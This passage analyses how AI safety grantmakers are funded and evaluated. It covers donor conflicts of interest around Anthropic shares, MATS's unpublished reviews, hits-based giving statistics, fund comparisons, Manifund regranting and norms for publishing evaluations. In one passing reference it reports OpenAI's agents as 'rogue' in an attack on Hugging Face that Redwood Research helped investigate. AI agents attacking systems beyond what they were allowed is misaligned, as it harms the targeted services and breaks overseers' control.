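Moving the shares to a nonprofit removes the personal profit, but the nonprofit still has more to give away if Anthropic succeeds. If a grantee published a finding that lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, a $12 billion stake would lose $120 million. A researcher who depends on the same donors may soften a criticism without being threatened or asked to.

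Some evidence counts against the simplest version of this worry. Moskovitz says he and Tuna invested to promote safety, and he has publicly called for Anthropic and its competitors to slow down, which would probably lower the value of the shares. Most of the money that Coefficient Giving has directed so far came from Facebook, not Anthropic.

Protos reported a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Protos did not verify the claim, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Outsiders can't settle the question without knowing which nonprofit holds the shares.

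METR says it has never accepted payment for an assessment that names a company, though AI companies give it free use of their models for testing. Barnes, who founded METR, has acknowledged that it is not immune to conflicting incentives. METR accepts donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and employees' donations must make up less than half of its funding. These rules limit the influence of any one employee, but METR would still lose funding if AI shares fell and many employees stopped giving at once.

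TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* extends this concern to the whole field. As more of the money for outside scrutiny comes from AI wealth, a fall in AI share prices could cut the budget just when scrutiny is most necessary. Coefficient Giving made the grant to Redwood Research in November 2025, before Redwood helped investigate the Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents. A critic could ask whether donors connected with Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, should be paying for that investigation, although OpenAI itself brought Redwood in.

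This kind of conflict will probably become more common. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the listing price. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, calls Coefficient Giving a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new AI wealth. Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving's predecessor, is married to Daniela Amodei and works at Anthropic. In the same sentence, Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

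Jaan Tallinn, the SFF's longtime funder, has described a similar policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. A critic told him that people could take an investment as an endorsement, and that holding shares can make it socially harder to speak out against the company later.

### The unpublished analyses of MATS

One of the evaluators in Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp was an alumnus of the camp. An alumnus who believes the camp helped their own career may easily believe that it helped others, though they also know what participants do there. The camp published the full assessment, including the estimate least flattering to it. A second evaluator with no connection to the camp could have rated a sample of the same participants to check whether the alumnus had been too generous.

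The auditor of the 17 training programmes said that richer programmes seemed to share fewer details than the camp did. In 2026 one of MATS's leaders responded that the camp had probably commissioned the assessment because its fundraising had largely failed, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. He said Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in great detail several times but had never published those investigations.

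He thought these investigations might well be better than an outsider's. Coefficient Giving employs most of the field's leading grantmakers, and judging a safety programme requires a detailed understanding of research that is still developing. Jobs and citations are easy to count, but experts disagree about whether RLHF was good for safety.

A commenter replied that evaluators in other fields almost universally prefer independent analysis, and that AI safety organisations too often claim to be exceptions. The commenter argued that choosing the best available grant is a different job from measuring what a programme caused. GiveWell, for example, recommends health grants but relies on specialists to measure their effects. Expertise in AI safety doesn't make someone good at impact evaluation, and few people in the field have trained in evaluation. The commenter also said that disagreement about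 what counts as a good result was no excuse, because Coefficient Giving must have used some criteria and could state them before the next study.

According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave it about $20 million in 2025, or 96% of its cash donations. This makes the question of independence more pressing, because the organisation that investigated MATS also provided nearly all of its cash donations, and the MATS leader was defending the judgement of his own main funder.

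Coefficient Giving has a strong reason to want accurate answers, since it would waste millions more by renewing a programme that didn't work. That makes its private analysis more trustworthy than a grantee's report. But the staff who recommended the earlier grants may not want to discover that they were wrong, and outsiders can't tell whether someone who hadn't recommended those grants checked the analysis.

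An analysis doesn't help other donors if they can't read it, however accurate it is. Another commenter said publication would confirm that an assessment had taken place, help applicants choose a programme and let other people improve the method. Someone from Manifund wanted Coefficient Giving to publish at least its rough estimates for grants above $10 million.

The disagreement narrowed as the discussion continued. The MATS leader agreed that an independent analysis by a capable team would be better than one by a programme or its funder. He supported the idea of a "GiveWell for AI safety" and said he would fund one himself if that weren't an obvious conflict of interest. He still worried about finding staff, because such a group would need the same experts that grantmaking organisations already struggle to hire.

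### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | What it prevents | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recusal | A vote by someone with a conflict | Colleagues may follow that person's advice anyway | Lost expertise |
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | The bias itself | Less privacy for staff and applicants |
| Registering outcomes in advance | Choosing whichever measure looks best | A poorly chosen measure | Less freedom to respond to surprises |
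| Raters who don't know who was funded | Favouring funded people when judging results | Bias in deciding what to rate | Work to remove identifying details |
| Outside evaluators | Programmes and funders marking their own work | The evaluator's wish for another contract | Money and scarce expertise |

Requiring grantmakers to disclose their conflicts of interest can discourage them from recusing themselves when the explanation would be embarrassing. *COI policies for grantmakers* suggests letting them say that they have a conflict without describing it. It also recommends publishing the policy so that applicants can tell when a grantmaker isn't following it.

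Registering outcomes matters most when a programme could measure success in many ways. Suppose a training programme has no effect, and its staff test five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking statistically significant by luck. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. If the staff report only the significant result, readers will think the programme works.

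A programme that chooses which outcomes to measure in advance can still hide the result. One commenter on the audit pointed out that MATS could privately compare its accepted and rejected applicants, then give the data to an evaluator only if it liked the result. To prevent this, the programme would have to register the analysis publicly before looking at the data and commit to publishing whatever it finds.

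Blind rating is easiest for career outcomes. Suppose a rater compares 100 people who just got into a programme with 100 who just missed, and ten in each group have jobs that might or might not count as AI safety. If the rater counts all ten for the participants and none for the others, a programme with no effect will appear to raise the success rate by ten percentage points. Removing the names and any mention of the programme from the career summaries largely solves this. It is much harder to hide the authorship of an alignment paper from an expert who knows everyone working on the subject.

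An outside evaluator's independence depends heavily on who hires them. A programme that chooses its own evaluator can pick someone lenient, as companies sometimes do with consultants. An evaluator paid by Coefficient Giving has to criticise the field's largest funder while hoping for more work from it. Several funders could share the cost and let the evaluator publish without their approval, as METR can at Anthropic.

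## Judging a whole fund when few grants carry most of the value

Even an independent evaluator with access to every file would find it hard to tell a good alignment fund from a mediocre one, because a fund's record depends so heavily on one or two highly successful grants.

### Hits-based giving

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016) explained why Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work that would probably fail. In Karnofsky's example, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A funder who cares only about the average result should prefer the second grant if success would prevent 6,000 deaths instead of 5,000.

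Open Philanthropy cited past hits such as the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill. It acknowledged that looking only at successes might mislead, but argued that these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their issues. However, each donor on a short list could still have funded many failed projects.

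This approach also removes most of the usual warning signs of a bad decision. Open Philanthropy would not require strong evidence, expert agreement or a convincing public justification, because such requirements could exclude the best opportunities. It expected outsiders to see many of its decisions as speculative and poorly informed, and accepted some risk that those outsiders would be right.

Suppose a fund makes ten grants like the gamble in the example. If the fund is right that each has a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that all ten fail. If it is too optimistic and the true chance is 1%, there is a 90% chance that all ten fail. After ten failures, an observer who initially thought the two cases equally likely should believe there is a 72% chance that the fund is too optimistic. That is a reason for concern, but a fund with good judgement could easily have the same record.

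The current version of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and sees this as a practical reason to favour less risky grants. It says it doesn't fund projects when it is unsure what success would look like. It also names three hits (in protein design, housing policy and farm animal welfare) and some disappointments, including gene-drive research against malaria, but none of these examples concerns AI safety.

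In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) offered $1,500 for a study of that question. Nobody appears to have published a count of hits among alignment grants.

### Two funds with 25 grants each

Suppose each grant from a weaker fund has a 4% chance of being a hit, and each grant from a stronger fund has an 8% chance. If both funds make 25 grants, the stronger fund will average 23 misses and the weaker fund 24, even though the stronger fund is twice as good.

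Chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that a grant is a hit, and n is the number of grants. The weaker fund has a 64% chance of at least one hit, and the stronger fund has an 88% chance. The last column below shows the probability that a fund is the stronger one, for a donor who started with even odds.

| Hits in 25 grants | Weaker fund | Stronger fund | Chance that this is the stronger fund |
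|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 12% | 26% |
| One | 38% | 27% | 42% |
| Two | 19% | 28% | 60% |
| Three or more | 8% | 32% | 81% |

The weaker fund is more likely to produce exactly one hit. If a fund has only one celebrated grant out of 25, a donor should therefore be slightly less confident in it than before, at least when choosing between these two funds.

When each fund has made 25 grants, the stronger fund has more hits 61% of the time, the weaker has more 18% of the time, and otherwise they tie. A donor who picks the fund with more hits, and tosses a coin if they tie, will choose the stronger fund about 72% of the time. A donor who must choose between them should use the hit counts, but they are far from proof of which fund is stronger.

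Researchers usually want at most a 5% chance of finding a difference between two equally good funds and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of grants they would need from each fund is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to the 80% power. With hit rates of 4% and 8%, n is about 550. The LTFF would take 16 years to make that many grants at its 2020 pace, by Bergal's figures, and about two years at its pace in the year to March 2023. But such rapid growth also makes a fund's earlier record a poorer guide to its later one.

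This calculation is also generous because it assumes that everyone can recognise a hit and that all hits are equally valuable. If one hit is worth 100 times as much as another, the number of hits is an even weaker guide to a fund's total value.

A few dozen grants can show more about common events. If 80% of one fund's grantees finish their planned work and only 50% of another's do, about 36 grants from each fund are enough to detect the difference. Detecting a very large gap in hit rates, such as 2% against 20%, takes about 45 from each. So a record of this size can expose a fund whose grantees often fail to deliver, but it usually can't rank two competent funds by how well they find hits. Sempere's success rates for the LTFF also measure whether ordinary grants met expectations.

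### Reading the reasons for grants

An evaluator can learn more from the fund's reasoning. They could pick 20 grants and 20 rejections at random and read the notes that staff wrote before deciding. For a risky grant, staff should have written down how much good the best plausible result would do, since the risk is only justified if that benefit is large enough. A note like "Strong applicant, useful project" gives no reason to accept a 90% chance of failure. Staff should also have recorded the best arguments against the grant and whether another funder might pay.

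An evaluator can apply Open Philanthropy's own distinction between a hits-based mentality and arrogance by checking whether staff state their uncertainty and have worked hard to understand the case against their idea.

Evaluators should ideally read the internal notes on a grant, not just the public write-up. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had staff other than the grant investigator write the public version, after decision-makers had approved the basic ideas behind the grant, so that investigators wouldn't avoid good projects that were hard to explain. An evaluator who judged only the public versions could give investigators a reason to avoid those projects again. Judging by internal notes still favours grantmakers who write well, and someone with excellent judgement may not be able to explain it.

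Forecasts provide a partial check on this. If staff make four predictions for each of 25 grants, the evaluator can check the calibration of 100 predictions instead of relying on one or two very successful grants. But someone can be very good at predicting whether a team will publish on time and still have no talent for finding exceptional projects.

### Missed opportunities

A fund can also look at rejected applicants who later did well. Suppose it gives $50,000 each to 100 of 500 applicants. Three years later, it looks up all 500 and counts how many did well.

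| | Funded | Rejected | Hit rate if funded | Hit rate if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | 6 hits in 100 | 4 hits in 400 | 6% | 1% |
| Fund B | 6 hits in 100 | 24 hits in 400 | 6% | 6% |

Fund A rejected four of the ten applicants who became hits. If it couldn't distinguish those four from the others it rejected, it would have had to spend another $20 million to fund all four, or $5 million per hit, compared with about $830,000 for each hit it did fund. Fund B can show its donors just as many hits, but its choices seem no better than a lottery.

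The comparison makes both funds look better than they are, because a grant can help someone succeed. Some rejected applicants may also have given up for lack of money, and they would count as failures even though the fund's decision may have caused them to fail.

A mistaken rejection sometimes does little harm. If another funder paid for the project a month later, the fund misjudged the applicant, but the world lost only a month of the work, and the fund could spend its money on something else. For a similar reason, Open Philanthropy hesitated to fund projects that suited other funders. The most damaging mistakes are rejections of projects that nobody else funded, which are also the hardest to find.

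The fund should reread its notes on each apparent miss. If staff repeatedly rejected future hits because the applicants had no academic post, they can change how they judge applicants. If the reasons differ each time, there may be no lesson to learn.

### Grants near the threshold

Donors also need to know what their own money would pay for. If a fund would make its best grants anyway, an extra donation goes to projects that it would otherwise narrowly reject. Each of those projects might have a 2% chance of being a hit, even if the average across the fund is 8%.

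The Long-Term Future Fund tried to show donors such projects by publishing fictionalised versions of nine grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months. Four were for technical research on AI safety.

| Fictionalised project | What the grant would pay for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Studying deception and awareness of context in language models | One researcher for 6 months | $60,000 |
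| A test of how strongly language models pursue goals | Three people for 3 months | $65,000 |
| Replacing parts of an interpretability tool with readable programs | Weekend work | $6,000 |
| A framework for predicting how AI systems behave | Three years of a PhD | $175,000 |

Donors have a reason to give if they find these projects exciting, but may otherwise prefer another fund, however impressive the LTFF's past hits were. But the descriptions mostly list the applicants' strengths and don't explain why the fund hesitated. One reader complained that the post didn't say which projects had passed.

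An outside evaluator with access to the applications could mix 20 narrow acceptances with 20 narrow rejections and ask experts to judge them without seeing the fund's decisions. The experts probably won't agree on which are which, since reviewers are poor at ranking similar proposals. The evaluator would learn more from how many of the 40 the experts would fund. If they would fund nearly all of them, the fund could make good use of more money, and if they would fund very few, its threshold may be too low.

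### Giving What We Can's evaluations

In 2023 Giving What We Can evaluated the LTFF and the Emerging Challenges Fund, which Longview Philanthropy ran for the general public. Giving What We Can wanted to decide which funds to recommend and how to divide its own Risks and Resilience Fund. Both of the funds it evaluated also supported work outside AI.

Giving What We Can's researchers could read nearly all of Longview's reasoning for several of the fund's grants, but for the rest they saw only what Longview had told donors (Townsend 2023, *Evaluation report*). They also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's other grants or investigations, along with internal process documents and a list of advisers. They saw only one proposal that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded, so they could say little about missed opportunities.

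The evaluators looked at the quality of Longview's process, the cost-effectiveness of its past grants, and how the fund compared with the LTFF. They liked that Longview consulted qualified experts, considered what other funders would do, and wrote down the case against its grants. But its grant investigations were less consistent than they would have liked. Some included forecasts and others didn't, and one barely discussed how large the grant should be.

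The conclusion depended very little on results. The report describes one older grant for which the researchers compared Longview's forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had met or exceeded them. Longview's own follow-up documents hadn't checked those forecasts comprehensively. For a grant on a technical subject, the researchers found the reasoning logical but had to trust Longview and its advisers on most of the key premises.

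The evidence for the LTFF was similar. Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* recommends it for three reasons, none of which is something a grant achieved: the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, it could use much more money, and there was no clearly better alternative. Giving What We Can also thought the LTFF should record more and better reasons for its grants and answer applicants faster.

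It found no justifiable reason to prefer one fund over the other, so it recommended both and gave each half of the Risks and Resilience Fund's budget. The researchers could have missed a difference in quality, because they spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and meetings, and had limited expertise in the subject.

"No clearly better alternative" is also a comparative standard, so even a mediocre fund can meet it if there are few others. On the EA Forum, one reader said Giving What We Can's messaging had led them to assume the LTFF was comparable to GiveWell. Townsend replied that the aim was to help donors do the most good given their own worldview, which may not mean choosing the most thoroughly vetted fund. That aim is sensible, but donors could still mistake a recommendation for evidence of past impact.

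Giving What We Can also disclosed a conflict of interest. It had started the Emerging Challenges Fund in 2022 and wrote the fund's public reports until it handed the reporting to Longview partway through the evaluation. Townsend admitted that the reports had left out the possible downsides that Longview discussed internally.

Giving What We Can doesn't appear to have published a later evaluation of either fund. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed both among the organization's next priorities, but both funds are now closing. Donors have relied on the 2023 conclusions for almost three years. In 2025 alone, 2,171 people gave the Emerging Challenges Fund $1.5 million, according to Longview.

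In 2026 Giving What We Can approached eight candidates for evaluation in this area, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. Giving What We Can plans to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when that fund should have a record. But a record of a few months will contain almost no information about hits, so this evaluation will also have to depend mainly on the fund's process. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* treats it as a good sign that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund money they could have distributed themselves.

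### Giving successful regrantors bigger budgets

Manifund has to judge individual regrantors, whose records are even shorter than a fund's. In its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund suggests that with $5 million it could start 15 "proven" regrantors with $200,000 each and give 20 others $50,000 each. In a smaller programme, regrantors would start with $100,000 and get more if they made exciting grants.

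Manifund lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, an average of 15 each. If all 22 were equally skilled and each grant had a 4% chance of being a hit, about ten regrantors would have at least one hit, and two or three would have two or more. Manifund could easily mistake those two or three for its best judges.

Individual grantmakers differ widely from the averages. In the programme's 2025 cycle, Ryan Kidd made 38 of the 146 grants, while Ethan Perez and Alexandra Bates made two each. A simple count of hits would favour Kidd, and a hit rate based on two grants would be nearly meaningless.

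Raising the budgets of all four regrantors who funded Timaeus would also reward one success four times, and the size of that success is uncertain. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* calculates the 53-fold return by giving Timaeus 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million grant:

Return = (20% × $160 million) / $599,700 raised by Timaeus in 2023 ≈ 53

About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. If Timaeus gets half the credit for Resolution, the return on the grant would be 133-fold. If it deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the grant alone would not repay Manifund's whole $5.2 million regranting budget by this measure.

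Shifting money towards regrantors with past hits is likely to help a little, even though hits depend partly on luck. Suppose half the regrantors have a 4% hit rate, half have an 8% rate, and each makes 15 grants. Those with at least one hit will have an average underlying rate of 6.4%, compared with 5.4% for those with none. But if Manifund gave the whole budget to the regrantors with hits, the overall hit rate would rise only from 6% to 6.4%, and about two-fifths of the regrantors would lose their money. Manifund values regrantors partly because each knows people that others don't, and losing those contacts could easily cancel out the gain.

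Manifund suggests that grantmaking may be a skill that improves with practice. If so, experienced regrantors could deserve larger budgets even without any hits. Manifund has also compared a regranting budget to retroactive funding for past good work. If the budget is a reward, luck matters more, because equally good regrantors may receive very different amounts.

How Manifund measures success will also affect which grants people make. If it counts later funding from Coefficient Giving as a hit, regrantors can improve their records by backing projects that Coefficient Giving was about to support anyway. But Manifund wants them to find people large funders don't yet know.

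Manifund can avoid some of these problems by judging the reasons for a grant, which it publishes. In October 2023, Joel Becker gave $7,200 to Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious, so that Long could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. According to Manifund, Becker argued that Long was a leading expert, had good connections at AI companies, and had projects that were nearly ready to start. Becker also argued that Long needed very little from the companies but was unsure whether to ask. A year later, Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

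Someone who had never heard of Eleos could still assess Becker's argument. Manifund could ask people unfamiliar with the grantees to rate each regrantor's explanations before anyone knows the results, then consider those ratings along with the regrantors' successful grants when deciding who gets $200,000 and who gets $50,000.

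## How much evaluation to pay for and what to publish

Rating the written reasons for all 331 of Manifund's regrants, at half an hour each, would take one person about a month. A fund has to decide whether an evaluation like this is worth paying for.

### What a review has to achieve

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants a year, worth $10 million in total, and spends five hours reviewing each one at $100 an hour. The review costs $50,000, or 0.5% of the budget. If the fund gives away another $10 million next year, the review pays for itself by making those grants more than 0.5% better.

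Replacing one worthless $100,000 grant with an average one would improve the total by 1%, but few grants are close to average in a field where a few hits account for most of the value. If five of the 100 grants account for 90% of the value, each hit is worth 18% of the total and each of the other grants about 0.1%. To recover the $50,000, the fund would then have to replace about five worthless grants with ordinary ones or raise its chance of finding one more hit by three percentage points.

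The fund will never know whether the review raised its hit rate, because detecting even a doubling takes hundreds of grants. It can more easily check whether the review changed any of the staff's decisions.

Five hours per grant is realistic for a quick judgement. Sempere estimated that his experiment with Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, counting everyone's time. At $100 an hour, evaluating 100 grants would cost $26,000 to $49,000. He thought further work on the method might reduce the time to one hour per grant, or $10,000 for 100 grants. He also guessed that funders connected with effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year, and calculated that the equivalent of 0.5 to 2 full-time staff could evaluate them all.

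These estimates are probably too low for small, obscure grants. Sempere chose participants who already knew something about Open Philanthropy's grants, because the research would otherwise have taken them too long. The evaluations they made in those hours were also rough, since the same person's two estimates for a grant often didn't overlap. For important decisions, he recommended slower methods, such as modelling each step of a grant's path to impact.

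### One large grant

Suppose a fund is deciding whether to renew a $5 million grant. It estimates an 80% chance that the project does twice as much good per dollar as the fund's other options, and a 20% chance that it achieves nothing. A careful review would identify a worthless project half the time, but would also wrongly label a good one worthless 5% of the time.

Gain from dropping a worthless project = 20% × 50% × $5 million = $500,000

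Loss from dropping a good project = 80% × 5% × $5 million = $200,000

The review is worth about $300,000 to the fund, so paying $20,000 for 200 hours of expert reading would be a bargain. Five hours would probably be too few. Daniel Dewey spent 100 hours on MIRI's research plans in 2016, which would cost $10,000 at this rate. That is 2% of the $500,000 grant that followed, but less than 0.3% of the $3.75 million that MIRI received a year later.

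The result depends on how accurate the reviewers are. If they judged 12.5% of good projects to be bad, a fund that always followed their advice would lose as much as it gained, so the review wouldn't be worth having even for free.

### When the findings can't change anything

A review won't improve a fund's decisions if the fund has already promised to renew the grant, or if its board will vote before the reviewers finish. Reviewing a single $20,000 grant to someone who has left the field is also pointless, unless the grant is part of a sample that could change how the fund chooses grants.

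The LTFF has closed, so a retrospective can't improve the fund's future grants, but it could help the Transformative AI Fund or a larger funder if they could read it. A $50,000 review would pay for itself if it made Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget, expected to be over $1 billion in 2026, 0.005% more effective. Some reviews may therefore be worth buying only if the fund will publish them.

### Scarce grantmakers and cheaper follow-up

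The $100 hourly rate is too low if the reviewer would otherwise be making grants. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed that only 30 to 60 full-time equivalents worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He expected them to direct more than $1 billion that year, or about $17 million to $33 million each. Five hundred hours of reviews would take a quarter of one grantmaker's year, enough time to handle $4 million to $8 million in grants. The former grantmaker had regularly seen plausibly fundable proposals wait too long or get rejected because nobody had time to assess them properly.

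A fund can reduce this cost by having someone other than a grantmaker do the factual part of the review, such as finding papers, emailing grantees and recording where they work. An expert still has to decide whether a paper matters.

Language models could do some of the factual work. The evaluation specialist who audited 17 training programmes used AI to find and extract their published claims, then checked every figure against the live page. This is a sensible use, but it is only evidence that a model can help collect claims. Nobody appears to have published a test of how many hours models save in reviewing alignment grants, or how many results they miss.

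The savings may be modest. Suppose that two of the five hours are spent searching, one writing to people and two on judgement. If a model replaces the searching with 15 minutes of checking, the whole review costs $32,500 instead of $50,000. A model that searches the web also can't find unpublished work, which was one of the main gaps in Sempere's review of the LTFF. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, he imagined automating such reviews with the reports grantees already submit, which would cover some of what a web search misses. A fund could test the model by having a person review 20 of the same grants without seeing its answers.

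### If there are only a few years left

Some people in the field consider careful evaluation a luxury when time is short. A MATS leader raised this as one objection to choosing a cohort by lottery. Another commenter on the audit went further, arguing that training programmes plainly worked and certainly weren't hurting anyone, so they should spend the money on a talented manager with a short-term target.

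A programme that hurts no one can still waste money and good mentors' time, so harmlessness is a weak defence. The argument from urgency is better, but it applies mainly to long studies. Suppose a fund gives away $10 million a year and starts one of three studies today. The table shows how much money it would still have to allocate when the results arrived.

| Study | Results arrive | If grants matter for 3 more years | If they matter for 10 |
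|---|---|---|---|
| Look up what applicants from 2024 are doing now | In 2 months | $28 million | $98 million |
| Follow the next cohort | In 2 years | $10 million | $80 million |
| Follow the next cohort for longer | In 5 years | Nothing | $50 million |

A funder who expects transformative AI soon therefore has good reason to reject a five-year study, but can still learn from past applicants because, as the auditor pointed out, looking back doesn't slow anything down. Rapid growth in funding strengthens the case for looking back, because a quick study of last year's small budget can improve next year's much larger one.

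Retrospective evaluation has drawbacks. The auditor warned that programmes collected application scores to choose participants, and shouldn't reuse them to study careers without applicants' consent or a documented legal justification. They should analyse the data without names. Programmes also change, so the results for 2024 may not apply to a cohort in 2027.

The MATS leader suggested a faster substitute, in which experts would assess participants' research at the end of the programme. This would give results within weeks, but only about the quality of the work. To estimate what MATS added, the experts would also need to assess comparable work by people who didn't attend.

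### Why Sempere kept most ratings private

After reviewing the LTFF's grants, Sempere (2021, *Measure is unceasing*) considered five options for what to publish, ranging from every evaluation to only a summary. He chose the totals and two individual evaluations, one of Robert Miles, a fairly public figure, and one of the organiser of the Moscow community centre, whom he asked for permission.

He thought some grantees would find public ratings unfair or stressful. Someone who had produced nothing might already feel bad, and a negative review could lead other people to treat them poorly. Most had probably taken a risk worth taking, and he didn't want to punish them for failing.

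His ratings were also speculative, and errors would have done more harm in published individual ratings than in totals. If one in ten of his 23 ratings was wrong, about two people would have had a false judgement attached to their names. In the totals, overly harsh and overly generous ratings would partly cancel out.

Sempere put the question to EA Forum readers in *What should the norms around privacy and evaluation in the EA community be?*. One commenter said that if a quick search finds nothing, a reviewer should write that it is unclear what happened, not that the project failed. For example, a writer whose book can't be found might have become seriously ill. Sempere answered that finding nothing is still evidence, because people are more likely to write about successes than failures.

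Both points can be right. Suppose half of all projects succeed, and 70% of successes but only 20% of failures leave a public trace. If a search finds nothing, the chance that the project succeeded falls from 50% to 27%. That is a good reason for a fund to worry about a batch of grants with no visible results, but not to publicly call a particular person a failure, since more than a quarter of such judgments would be wrong.

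Another commenter worried that public ratings would discourage people from applying, especially to funds that support speculative work. *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* says that several people had said they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some feared a report would hurt their job prospects, and others might want money for mental health support without making that public.

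### What others lose

Sempere shared the full review with some of the LTFF's managers, some of whom found it at least somewhat useful. Without access to it, other funders couldn't use it to avoid the same mistakes, grantees couldn't correct errors about their own work, and a researcher whose project had failed couldn't find out whether similar projects had gone better.

GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) shows what funders can learn from a detailed public review. GiveWell found that New Incentives, which runs a cash transfer programme in Nigeria, had achieved about twice as much per dollar as expected, partly because the programme had grown and found cheaper ways to operate, and partly because Nigeria's currency had lost value, so dollars bought more. Another funder might be able to copy the savings but shouldn't count on a devaluation. A table that recorded the grant only as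 "better than expected" would leave out this distinction.

Publishing also creates work. An EA Funds staff member said the LTFF had written fairly detailed reasons for its grants when it made 27 in a round, but that this was much harder at about 200 a year. In the same discussion, someone predicted that if Open Philanthropy published its internal analyses, readers would find errors and expect it to spend time responding. He wanted the analyses public, but thought readers would first have to accept mistakes in them.

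Others pointed out that GiveWell has revised its estimates many times after public criticism, and dropped whole programmes, without losing its good reputation. GiveWell exists to advise the public, so it has more reason to accept such criticism than a fund with one or two donors. One participant suggested that such a fund could publish parts of the original applications instead, which would be cheaper.

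### Ways to publish

| What the fund publishes | What others can learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Totals for each rating | How often grants met expectations | Nobody can check a particular rating |
| Named ratings, with consent | What happened to each project and why | People whose projects failed may refuse |
| Cases without names | Why certain kinds of project fail | Readers may recognise the grantee |
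| Public project pages | The plan, the reasons for funding it and any updates | Some people won't apply |

If a fund publishes evaluations only with grantees' consent, its record can look better than it is. Suppose 20 grants succeed and 20 fail, and 90% of the successful grantees agree to publication but only 30% of the others do. Readers will see 18 successes and six failures, a success rate of 75% instead of 50%. The fund can prevent this by publishing the totals for all 40 grants alongside the named cases. Someone replying to Sempere suggested that if a grantee refused, the reviewer could still report whether the rating was positive or negative without naming the grantee.

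Removing grantees' names works poorly in a small field. Many forum readers would recognise Robert Miles from "$39,000 for videos about AI alignment". A fund can combine several similar failures into one account or change some details, but this makes it harder for outsiders to correct mistakes. It could instead show the full ratings to a few other funders under a confidentiality agreement, which would help those funders but not the grantees.

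Public project pages avoid some of these problems because applicants know from the start what others will see. Manifund's pages let anyone compare a proposal with its results. They suit organisations and people who are comfortable with publicity, but a fund that accepted only public applications would lose some of the applicants EA Funds was trying to attract.

Donors have asked EA Funds for a compromise, and one suggested that it report spending by broad category without naming anyone, for example $100,000 on mental health support in the last quarter. The person who had announced the change liked the idea, but thought some grantees might not want to appear even in a broad category. A later head of EA Funds said it referred private grants to private funders so that public donors wouldn't pay for work they couldn't see.

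These options work best together. A fund could publish totals for all its grants, named reviews of organisations and large grants, and named reviews of individuals only if they agree. Organisations can usually withstand criticism better than a researcher living on a six-month grant. One reply to Sempere also considered any organisation that asks the public for money open to criticism.

The author of a named review should normally show it to the grantee before publishing it. Organisations often care about details that seem trivial to a reviewer, and correcting them makes the rest of the review more credible. The reviewer can limit the delay by setting a deadline in the first email. Arb Research let AI Safety Camp's organisers comment on its assessment before publication and said so at the top, so readers can take into account that the organisers had a chance to influence the text.

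### ML4Good's assessment

The 2026 audit led at least one programme to publish more. ML4Good (2026), which runs AI safety bootcamps, had written an impact assessment for a funding application but hadn't made it public. It released the assessment and, the next day, commented on the audit to say that the audit had nudged it to do so.

ML4Good said the assessment gave a response rate and a cost per outcome, tried to estimate the results for people who hadn't replied, and stated the limitations beside the main figure. ML4Good had chosen its measures of success before surveying its alumni, but not before the courses ran.

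Publishing ML4Good's assessment probably cost very little, since the document already existed. But ML4Good wrote it to help raise money, so readers should examine it as carefully as any other funding application. Coefficient Giving's unpublished studies of MATS could be just as cheap to release, unless they contain confidential material.

The comparison group that ML4Good hopes to add for its next cohort may be too small to be very useful. Someone who has worked with ML4Good described a course that might take 15 people because only 15 met its standard. At that size, even the four European bootcamps it advertised for summer 2026 would have only about 60 participants combined. ML4Good will probably have to combine several rounds, or share data with other programmes, before it can learn much from the comparison.
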